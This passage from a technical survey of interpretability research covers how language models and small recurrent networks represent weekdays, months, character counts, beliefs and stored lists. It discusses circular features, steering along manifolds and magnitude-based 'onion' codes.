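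Weekdays fit the account less well, perhaps because people do not number them in a standard way. Copying from weekday questions into plain sums gave totals that were four too high if Monday counts as 1, which suggests that the model treats Monday as 5. But rotating the Fourier features worked best with Saturday as 0. These numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and for weekdays Feucht and colleagues rotated only the features with periods 2, 5 and 10, which are the same for 0 and 10. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

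### Why both results can be true

The two teams edited different tokens. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the starting day, before attention copied that day to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the last token, in layer 18. Editing the starting day would change the answer in the same way whether the model then rotated a point, added in base ten or looked the answer up in a memorised table, just as replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in the prompt would. The experiment by Engels and colleagues therefore shows that the circle carries the day into the calculation, but it can't show how the calculation works.

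In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the month questions from Engels and colleagues and edited activations by adding the difference between two months' averages. Edits to the starting month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and edits to the answer at the last token worked in the last third. Days and clock arithmetic gave similar results. The edits support this account of where and when the models use each piece of information, but they did not rely on a circle and are not evidence for any particular algorithm.

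The late circle that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral can also fit the newer account. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had computed the sum. A circle that appears this late is more likely to be a result of the calculation than part of how the model does it. The absence of an earlier circle is weak evidence by itself, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the five leading principal components, and Engels and colleagues saw a circle in Mistral only after removing other variation. Stronger evidence is that Llama gives 14, not 2, when the same activations are placed in a plain sum.

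Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral and Llama 3 8B may calculate differently. They also looked only at questions that count forwards, and did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. But their experiments do show that, for this model, the shape of a representation is not enough to infer the algorithm that uses it. The months lie on a circle with twelve positions, yet the model does not use the well-understood circular arithmetic that would suit it. Its calculation still involves circles, because Llama's base-ten addition uses circles with periods that come from the decimal system rather than the calendar.

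To state a goal in terms of months, one would therefore need to know which stage of the calculation the goal depends on. At the word "August", the month is an angle on a circle, and two linear readouts recover it. At the last token in layer 18, February can appear as 2, 14 or 26, and the features found there have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. No weighted sum of waves with those periods equals a wave with a period of 12. A linear readout of these features alone therefore cannot recover the position on the month circle exactly, even though the model is about to name the month.

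## Whether the weekday circle is continuous or seven separate states

A week has only seven days, so it is unclear whether the angles between those days on the weekday circle represent anything in a language model. If intermediate values, such as Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday, lie between the neighbouring days on the circle, the angle is a continuous variable, roughly the time of the week. Otherwise the model has seven separate states, and the circle is a curve researchers have drawn through them.

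Whether the circle is continuous affects both steering and any goal stated in terms of days. If the angle is continuous, moving an activation a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday should change the model's behaviour accordingly, and a formula for the goal needs a sensible value at every angle. With seven separate states, the formula needs only seven values.

Gupta and colleagues propose two conditions for calling the circle continuous. Ordinary inputs must produce activations between the days, and moving an activation to a point between two days must affect the model as an intermediate value would.

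### The case for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate values with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They took the activations at the day's name in layer 30 of Mistral 7B and plotted them in the plane of the unmodified day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version lay closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had the same effect. A continuous circle would produce this pattern, but the plots don't show whether the model uses these shifts.

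Wurgaft and colleagues compared the circle with the model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B their addition questions about days and recorded the activations in layer 28 of 32, at the token just before the answer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They also averaged the output probabilities for each answer and fitted a second curve through those, measuring the distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ as

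$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big\|_2 .$$

The output averages also form a loop in calendar order. When the answer is Wednesday, for example, most of the remaining probability goes to nearby days.

The team then steered between every pair of days along two paths. The first is the straight line from activation $h_0$ to $h_1$, given by $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The second follows the fitted curve, and the team calls steering along it manifold steering. On the way from Monday to Friday, manifold steering moved the probability through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Straight-line steering made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, words unrelated to the task sometimes received more probability than any single day.

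The table gives two measures for each of four concepts. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
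| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the outputs' own curve. For days of the week, the path of the activations they found matched the original activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

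These results are strong evidence that a straight line is a poor route from one day to another, but weaker evidence that the points between neighbouring days mean anything. The correlations compare distances between the seven averages, so seven separate states in calendar order would also score close to 1 if the gaps between them were similar in both spaces. The output curve is also an interpolation. Halfway between certainty about Monday and certainty about Tuesday, it gives each day half the probability, but an unedited prompt may never produce that answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work for general readers, describes the days as seven clusters in both spaces.

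If the seven days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distances between them would correlate at 0.99 with the distances around the circle. The measured correlation in layer 28 is 0.89, which suggests that the days also differ in directions outside a single plane, as we would expect from the smaller circles in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

### Steps in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues built the curve in the same way but edited the model much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation at the day's name in layer 2, and measured the effect at the final full stop. With $c_s$ for the average activation of the day in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ for the point at position $u$ on the curve, the edited activation is

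$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s ,$$

where $a$ is the original activation. They chose sentences that do not call for a day as the next word, because having to answer with a day might itself force the model into seven states. At the full stop, the seven day names together received about 2% of the probability, compared with 74% at the answer position in the arithmetic questions.

Moving around the curve at a constant speed changed the outputs in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The activations in later layers followed the same pattern, which became more pronounced from layer to layer.

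Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how strongly a tiny change in the layer 2 activation affects layer 28. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, separated by more sensitive boundaries. The researchers computed the matrix of derivatives at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, and measured overall sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel.

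The size of this effect depends on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Model | Changes along the circle | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

Movement around the circle therefore produces large steps in Llama and Mistral, but the overall sensitivity varies much less. The spokes are almost absent in GPT-2 XL.

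The seven day names in the vocabulary account for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it. Moving around the circle changes the logits of the day names considerably, even when the model is very unlikely to name a day. Removing those names from the output made the effect much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The strongest sevenfold rhythm appeared in the logits of words that have nothing to do with days.

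#### Why early and late edits disagree

To find out why their results differed from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the arithmetic questions. Editing the starting day in layer 2 produced steps again, while editing the answer position in layer 28 produced smooth changes. Their explanation is that an edit close to the output passes almost directly into the logits, while the layers after an early edit can amplify some differences and suppress others.

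On this account, smooth changes under late steering are weak evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. If the logits depend almost linearly on the activation, moving gradually between the activations for any two answers will shift probability gradually from one to the other, even if the answers are as unrelated as "cat" and "seven".

If the output changes in steps after an early edit, that is not conclusive either. Later layers could receive a continuous time of the week and reduce it to a day because the sentence needs only the day, much as a thermostat measures a continuous temperature but only switches the heating on or off. Ruling this out requires checking whether any inputs produce positions between the days.

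### Looking for inputs between the days

#### Time of day

Time of day is the most obvious candidate for a value between two weekdays. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the activations at the day's name. The first principal component tracked the clock time, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane.

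The remaining 0.2% did shift the days as Engels and colleagues had seen, with early times moving a day towards the previous one and late times moving it towards the next. But no clock time shifted a day by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If midnight lay halfway between two evenly spaced days, the shifts would reach about 26 degrees in each direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, so even these small shifts may not encode the time.

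The team then tested whether the model uses them. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02, or about a minute. They also tried edits of the same length along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that does not follow the circle. These made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, which shows that an edit of that size at that word can change the predicted time.

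Llama therefore represents the time of day at the day's name, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The shifts that Engels and colleagues observed within the plane are real, but they look more like a side effect than the way Llama encodes the hour. This is consistent with the idea that the representation is a sum of separate contributions, with the day in one plane and the hour in other directions. A formula for "late in the week" that used only the angle in the weekday plane would miss the hour.

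#### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other. They recorded the layer 28 activations at the final full stop.

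As the sentences became less certain, the points moved towards the centre instead of around the circle. At an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than at full certainty, but in both cases their angle was about a fifth of a day from the nearest spoke. Once a sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the points were on that day's spoke. Averaging all the points for an even split would have hidden the clustering near the spokes, because the average of two clusters lies between them.

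Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. The test is least decisive for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, because their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The test also covered only the weekday plane, and the model could represent uncertainty elsewhere, as it does with clock time.

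#### Days in ordinary text

Time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what the gaps might contain, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary text. They took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and plotted the rest in it.

At first, points seemed to fill the gaps between days on the circle. The typical scatter among points for the same day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find out how much of this scatter came from the preceding text, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

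The text mostly shifted the whole circle and left its orientation largely unchanged. Subtracting the average removes any shift that all seven days share, but it would not remove a rotation, so if some texts had rotated the days partway round the circle, the points would still have been in the gaps between days. Without subtracting the average, a measured angle can fall between two days even when nothing in the text suggests an intermediate time.

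#### What remains open

For Llama, the evidence favours seven states. The sensitivity pattern is weak evidence on its own, since Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether they reliably identify natural activations. The searches for inputs between the days are more persuasive, though they could have missed an intermediate quantity that is rare in web text.

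If the conclusion is right, a goal about days is easier to state than the circle suggests, because it needs only one value for each day. Linear readouts can supply those values with the help of the smaller circles. The days would also be a finite set of points again, and the strict mixture condition for reducible features has a loophole for finite sets.

Days are discrete, however, and people rarely need a word for something between Monday and Tuesday. The researchers suggest testing colours next. *MAxBench* (2026) offers a way to compare many concepts. It samples points from a proposed representation, including points between the averages for known values, inserts them into the model, and checks whether the outputs stay within the concept and cover all of it. Passing this test would not establish continuity, because a point between Monday and Tuesday that produces "Monday" also stays within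 the concept.

### Positions that represent degrees of belief

In some networks, intermediate positions do represent uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known rules.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer knows this rule but not the current position in the cycle, and sees a 1. It is either the fixed 1, in which case a random bit comes next, or a random bit that happened to be 1, in which case a 0 comes next. The first possibility has a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. If another 1 follows, the observer can be certain that the next symbol is 0. In general, if the row vector $\eta$ lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, seeing the symbol $x$ changes them to

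$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the other points represent mixtures of probabilities. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, with smaller and smaller copies of the same pattern. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and found a linear map from its 64-dimensional final activations to the triangle that closely reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so fitting a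 map does not produce a fractal from just any data.

In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's representations, taken across all layers, matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for symbols after the next one. These experiments show that the beliefs are linearly accessible, but they did not include interventions, so they don't show how the network uses the beliefs.

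Llama's uncertainty about days looks different, at least within the weekday plane. In a triangle of beliefs, an even split between two states lies halfway along the line between their corners. If the same rule held for two days three steps apart on an even circle, the point would lie at an angle midway between them and at 22% of the original distance from the centre. The points that Gupta and colleagues measured stayed near one of the two days, at about three quarters of their original distance from the centre.

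#### The mean and spread of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found intermediate positions in the activations of a pretrained language model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so it had estimated the mean and standard deviation from the list. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along one curve, and varying the standard deviation moved them along another, roughly perpendicular to the first.

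Linear probes trained to tell nine means apart were 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% in the last. Probes for nearby means had similar directions, but a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked less well the further the tested means were from that pair. Linear probes can therefore identify every mean, but no single direction can distinguish neighbouring means over the whole range.

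The team steered the model by moving its activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. On the straight path, the predicted distribution became much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. Using the straight path to change the model's estimate of the mean would therefore also make its predictions of individual numbers less certain.

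These edits were in the last layer, so smooth changes alone would be no better evidence of continuity than they were for weekdays. But a list with a mean of 500 is an ordinary input, so the researchers could compare the steered output with the model's output on such a list. Nobody has found a comparable input for a point between Monday and Tuesday.

Sarfati and colleagues also found a possible exception to the claim that contributions add. Combining the curves for the mean and the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations when both varied. The choice of variables could be part of the problem, as it was for the Othello network, because the logarithm of a normal density is a weighted sum of $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ rather than $\mu$ and $\sigma$. But if the model stored those two quantities as directions, changing the mean at a fixed standard deviation would trace a straight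 line, and the measured path is curved.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model uses a curved representation. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

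The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A single linear probe still recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a linear probe can read a feature that the model does not store along a line. In a dictionary much like an SAE, ten entries cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time.

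Character counts are also whole numbers, but the model separates them less clearly than days. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, so neighbouring counts overlap heavily. For days in ordinary text, the scatter left after correcting for context was only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days.

Interventions show that the model uses this subspace. Deleting it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one example, the line was 42 characters long so far, and replacing the model's activity in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether it broke the line before "aluminum".

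#### Why the model needs a curve

One of two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the extra dimensions is resolution. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between positions, while a curve can keep them apart with vectors of similar length.

The second is that a curve makes the comparison with the line width possible. An attention head scores earlier tokens by taking an inner product between vectors. As a simplified illustration, suppose the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ are angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$ on the same circle. If the head first rotates the count by $\omega\varepsilon$, the inner product is

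$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which is greatest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With only one number for each quantity, the inner product would be a multiple of $ik$, which keeps growing and has no peak at the end of the line. The real curve has more dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align it in this way. One such head gives similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

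The last step is close to linear. The number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked the places that needed a line break above the others 91% of the time.

#### Other models and other tasks

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. A linear probe for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also placed at most 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B. The signal peaked in later layers than in Claude, and three dimensions usually captured most of it. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results show only a correlation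 between the curve and skill at placing line breaks.

Training experiments support a causal link. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The curve appeared at about the same time as accurate predictions. Deleting the subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

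The position of a car in a simulated valley is an even clearer case of a continuous quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next video frame, then steered its representation of the car's position. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images and then a sudden jump. These images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation they also report between distances in activation space and in behaviour, which means little here because they calculated the behaviour from the activations.

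A model does not always need a curve to represent a quantity with many ordered values. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen compares numbers using linear representations. These may be enough because finding the larger of two numbers requires only the sign of their difference, which a model can get from a weighted sum of two directions. Detecting that a line is about to end, by contrast, requires an attention score that peaks at a particular difference between two quantities, which one direction for each quantity cannot provide.

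## Sequence memory stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

The weekday circle and the character-counting curve encode a value as a position on a curve, but some recurrent networks encode it as the length of a vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat lists of symbols. The networks give a symbol the same direction wherever it occurs in the list, and the length of the vector marks its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads the list by peeling off one layer at a time. They present it as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

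### Repeating a list from memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its memory of the sequence in one fixed-size vector, the hidden state. In the repeat task, the network reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and must repeat the tokens in the same order. The hidden state must therefore contain the whole list when the signal arrives. As the network repeats the list, each token it outputs becomes its next input.

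The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At step $t$, a GRU computes a candidate state $u_t$ from the current token and the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and then mixes the candidate with the previous state:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t, \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, and $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of the update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the corresponding entry of the old state the candidate replaces, from almost none when the gate is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

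Csordás and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, with 48 to 1,024 entries in the hidden state, on a million sequences. On 5,000 new sequences, the two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% without error, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

The team first hypothesized that each position in the list has its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. To find these subspaces, they used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many dimensions belong to each position. If the base list is "X d Y c" and the source list is "b 4 a 1", copying the subspaces for the first and third positions from source to base should make the network output "b d a c".

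The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. It could then repeat a list by matching the token it has just produced with the first member of a stored pair and outputting the second. This method fails when a token occurs twice, so a network that used it would also need another mechanism.

The third hypothesis, storage by magnitude, came from inspecting the gates of the networks that the first two hypotheses could not explain. The table shows the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the predicted list, averaged over five networks of each size.

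| Size of hidden state | Lists repeated correctly, no edit | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Networks with 512 or more entries in their hidden state have a separate subspace for each position. Subspaces for pairs explain how the networks with 256 entries store the sequence, and they account for about half of the edits at 128. At 48 and 64, only the magnitude edits worked. The single-position edits were a harder test than the other two kinds, because they replaced about half of the list at once instead of one token. That difference can't explain the results in the smallest networks, because the pair edits also failed there despite replacing only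 one token.

To test whether DAS works badly in small spaces, the team trained networks that received no feedback while repeating the list. In those with 64 entries, pair edits succeeded 95% of the time, so DAS can find such subspaces in a small network that has them.

### How closing gates set the scale

In a network with 1,024 entries, different gates close abruptly at different positions. Each group of entries then keeps the values it had when its gates closed, which gives every position its own subspace. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together.

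A gate that closes gradually marks the order of tokens by storing earlier ones at larger scales. Suppose the gates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive tokens, and each candidate depends only on the current token. The first token enters at a scale of 0.5, and the next two updates multiply it by 0.9 and 0.99, leaving about 0.45. The second token ends up at about 0.10 and the third at 0.01. If the gate had stayed at 0.5, the scales would have been 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The latest token would then be the largest, which is better suited to repeating the list backwards.

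To test whether the networks rely on these scales, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E[i]$ for each token $i$ and a scale for each position $j$,

$$s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are vectors with one entry for each dimension of the hidden state, and the exponential term does most of the work. To change the token at position $j$ from $i$ to $i'$, they computed

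$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E[i'] - E[i])$$

and let the unmodified network repeat the list from there. These are the edits that succeeded 83% and 87% of the time in the smallest networks. When the team fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer decay exponentially, the success rate was only 21%.

Storing position by magnitude reduces the number of directions a network needs. Thirty tokens and nine positions make 270 token-position combinations, and a code with a separate direction for each would have to fit 270 directions into 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion representation needs only 30 distinguishable directions, which it reuses at nine magnitudes.

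### A list stored in two dimensions

Let the tokens be $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (-1, 0)$, and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list $a, b, a$ is then

$$1\cdot(1,0) + 0.1\cdot(0,1) + 0.01\cdot(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

Decoding starts with the inner product of the state and each token vector. The scores are 1.01 for $a$, 0.1 for $b$ and −1.01 for $c$, so the first token is $a$. Subtracting $a$ at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1), where $b$ scores highest, so the second token is $b$. Subtracting $b$ at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is $a$.

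Adding $0.1\,(c - b) = (-0.1, -0.1)$ to the original state changes the second token from $b$ to $c$ and gives (0.91, 0). The first token is still $a$. Subtracting $a$ leaves (−0.09, 0), where $c$ scores highest. Subtracting $c$ at scale 0.1 then leaves (0.01, 0), which is $a$ again, so the edited state holds the list $a, c, a$.

Reading the stored sequence requires peeling, but the edit didn't, because it only added a known vector. The second coordinate behaves like a decimal number whose digits record where $b$ occurs, so 0.10 means that $b$ is only in second place, and 1.01 means that it is in first and third place. No weighted sum of the coordinates extracts the middle digit, because any direction that responds to a token in second place responds ten times as strongly to the same token in first place.

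Csordás and colleagues built a trainable model on this principle, in which each scale is $\gamma = 0.4$ times the one before. When $\gamma$ is below 0.5, every token outweighs all the later ones combined, because $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1. After the start signal, the scales restart with a negative sign. Each token the model outputs is fed back as input, and the update that stored the token now subtracts it. All five training runs solved the task perfectly.

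### Probes that peel and probes that do not

If the small GRUs work the same way, a probe that reads all positions at once should fail on them. The table shows how often several probes recovered the list from a hidden state with 64 entries. The two columns are for networks trained with and without feedback, and both kinds had learned the repeat task.

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
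|---|---|---|
| Linear, all positions at once | 1% | 89% |
| Multilayer network, all positions at once | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Peeling probe | 97% | 96% |

The peeling probe classifies the dominant token, subtracts that token's learned vector, scaled for its position, and repeats. It recovered 97% of the lists, which shows that the networks trained with feedback hold the whole list in their hidden states. The ordinary multilayer probe is also nonlinear, but it recovered only 4%. A researcher who tried only that probe and a linear one could easily have concluded that the information was absent.

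The right-hand column shows that a small hidden state does not force a network to use an onion representation. Without feedback, networks of the same size learned a code that a linear probe can mostly read, presumably because they could not peel off the layers. With a hidden state of 48 entries, the networks without feedback did not learn the task well, while those with feedback repeated 95% of the lists, so magnitude coding seems to have made the task learnable for the smallest networks.

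In the intermediate case, networks with 256 entries, a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists, but swapping the subspaces of single positions worked only 18% of the time. DAS learns a rotation, so the subspaces it finds are always perpendicular to one another, whereas a linear probe can also separate positions whose vectors overlap, as the probes for "cat" and "happy" did. A feature can therefore be easy to read linearly even when no subspace holds only that feature.

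### In what sense this is nonlinear

The intervention formula treats the hidden state as a sum:

$$h \approx s_1 \odot E[i_1] + s_2 \odot E[i_2] + \dots + \text{remainder}.$$

One can define a feature for each combination of token and position, such as "$b$ is in second place", equal to 1 when true and 0 otherwise. Each feature contributes a fixed vector, $s_j \odot E[i]$, and the contributions add up. This is a linear representation by the definition Garg and colleagues use.

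The two-dimensional example lacks the other property, linear accessibility. The vectors for $b$ in first, second and third place are parallel, so no linear probe can give 1 for one place and 0 for the other two. A probe that gives 1 when $b$ is in second place, for example, must give 10 when $b$ is in first place.

The example also works only because a token is either present or absent. If tokens could be present to different degrees, $b$ in first place at a tenth of its usual strength would have the same representation as $b$ in second place at full strength. An onion representation therefore meets only half of Olah's definition of linearity, because contributions add but a vector's length encodes the token's position instead of its strength.

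#### Evidence that writing is additive

The edits by Csordás and colleagues are indirect evidence for a sum. A more direct test comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained GRUs and two other recurrent designs, with hidden states of 256 entries, to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. They then approximated the hidden states with the formula

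$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_j f_j\, r_j^{\top}\Big) + b,$$

where $f_j$ is a vector for the item in position $j$, $r_j$ is a vector for the position itself, and $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the entries of a matrix out in one column. When the network received this approximation instead of its own hidden state, it still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time, on average. The formula explained 94% of the variance. Yet linear probes read some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs noticeably less well than others.

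McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the same kind of sum to GRUs that reverse lists and to seven large language models. The close fits are not evidence of onion representations in language models, because the formula covers both onions and separate subspaces, depending on the position vectors $r_j$. If these vectors are linearly independent, for each position there is a linear operation that recovers its item exactly from the sum inside the brackets. In a pure onion, every $r_j$ is a multiple of the same vector, so no such operation exists.

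Trained networks can fall between these extremes, because each dimension of the hidden state may decay at its own rate. Suppose one dimension holds $x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another holds $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the first and second tokens. Their difference is $0.4x_2$, which depends only on the second token. With enough dimensions and enough variety in the rates, a linear probe could read every position even though all the tokens fade. The networks with 64 entries are far from allowing this, since the linear probe scored 1% on them.

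#### Whether it refutes the strong form

Csordás and colleagues are right about the strong form if it requires each feature to have its own direction, since "$b$ is in first place" and "$b$ is in second place" share a direction. Lee and colleagues also count the result as a counterexample, and list the feature as "token position". This label is slightly misleading, because the network has to recover which token occupies each position.

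The result is weaker evidence against additivity. Csordás and colleagues quote Olah's warning about representations that are not mathematically linear, but the contributions in an onion representation still add, and researchers can edit one token by adding a vector. But they cannot measure one token by projecting onto a direction, which would be an obstacle to stating any goal that depended on one item in a stored list, such as the second.

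### How far the evidence reaches

A successful magnitude edit does not by itself show that a network uses an onion representation. The edits also worked 95% of the time in networks with 512 entries and 94% in those with 1,024, although those networks have a separate subspace for each position. This is probably because the scale $s_j$ has its own value in every dimension, so a mixture of fast and slow rates can approximate gates that shut abruptly. Even in networks with 128 entries and no feedback, where swapping the subspaces for single positions worked every time, magnitude edits succeeded 76% of the time. The evidence for onion representations in the smallest networks is therefore the success of the magnitude edits combined with the failure of the subspace edits and the linear probe.

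These were also small networks of one design, trained on one artificial task that suits this kind of memory. Peeling gives access to a list only in order, so a network that had to retrieve the fifth token would first have to remove the four before it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion representations can't serve as a general store for this reason, and that it is unclear whether they would help on more complex tasks.

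Numerical precision also limits these codes. The networks learned them even with bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about eight binary digits. If each token's scale were 0.4 times that of the token before it, the ninth token's scale would be about 0.0007 times the first's. Numbers just below 1 in bf16 are about 0.004 apart, so an entry that already held a large contribution from the first token would lose the ninth to rounding. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the networks avoid this loss by spreading each token over many redundant entries, but they did not measure how much such a code can hold.

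They argue, though they did not test it, that large language models might still have a reason to use something similar, because these models also have to fit very many features into a limited space.

### Later work

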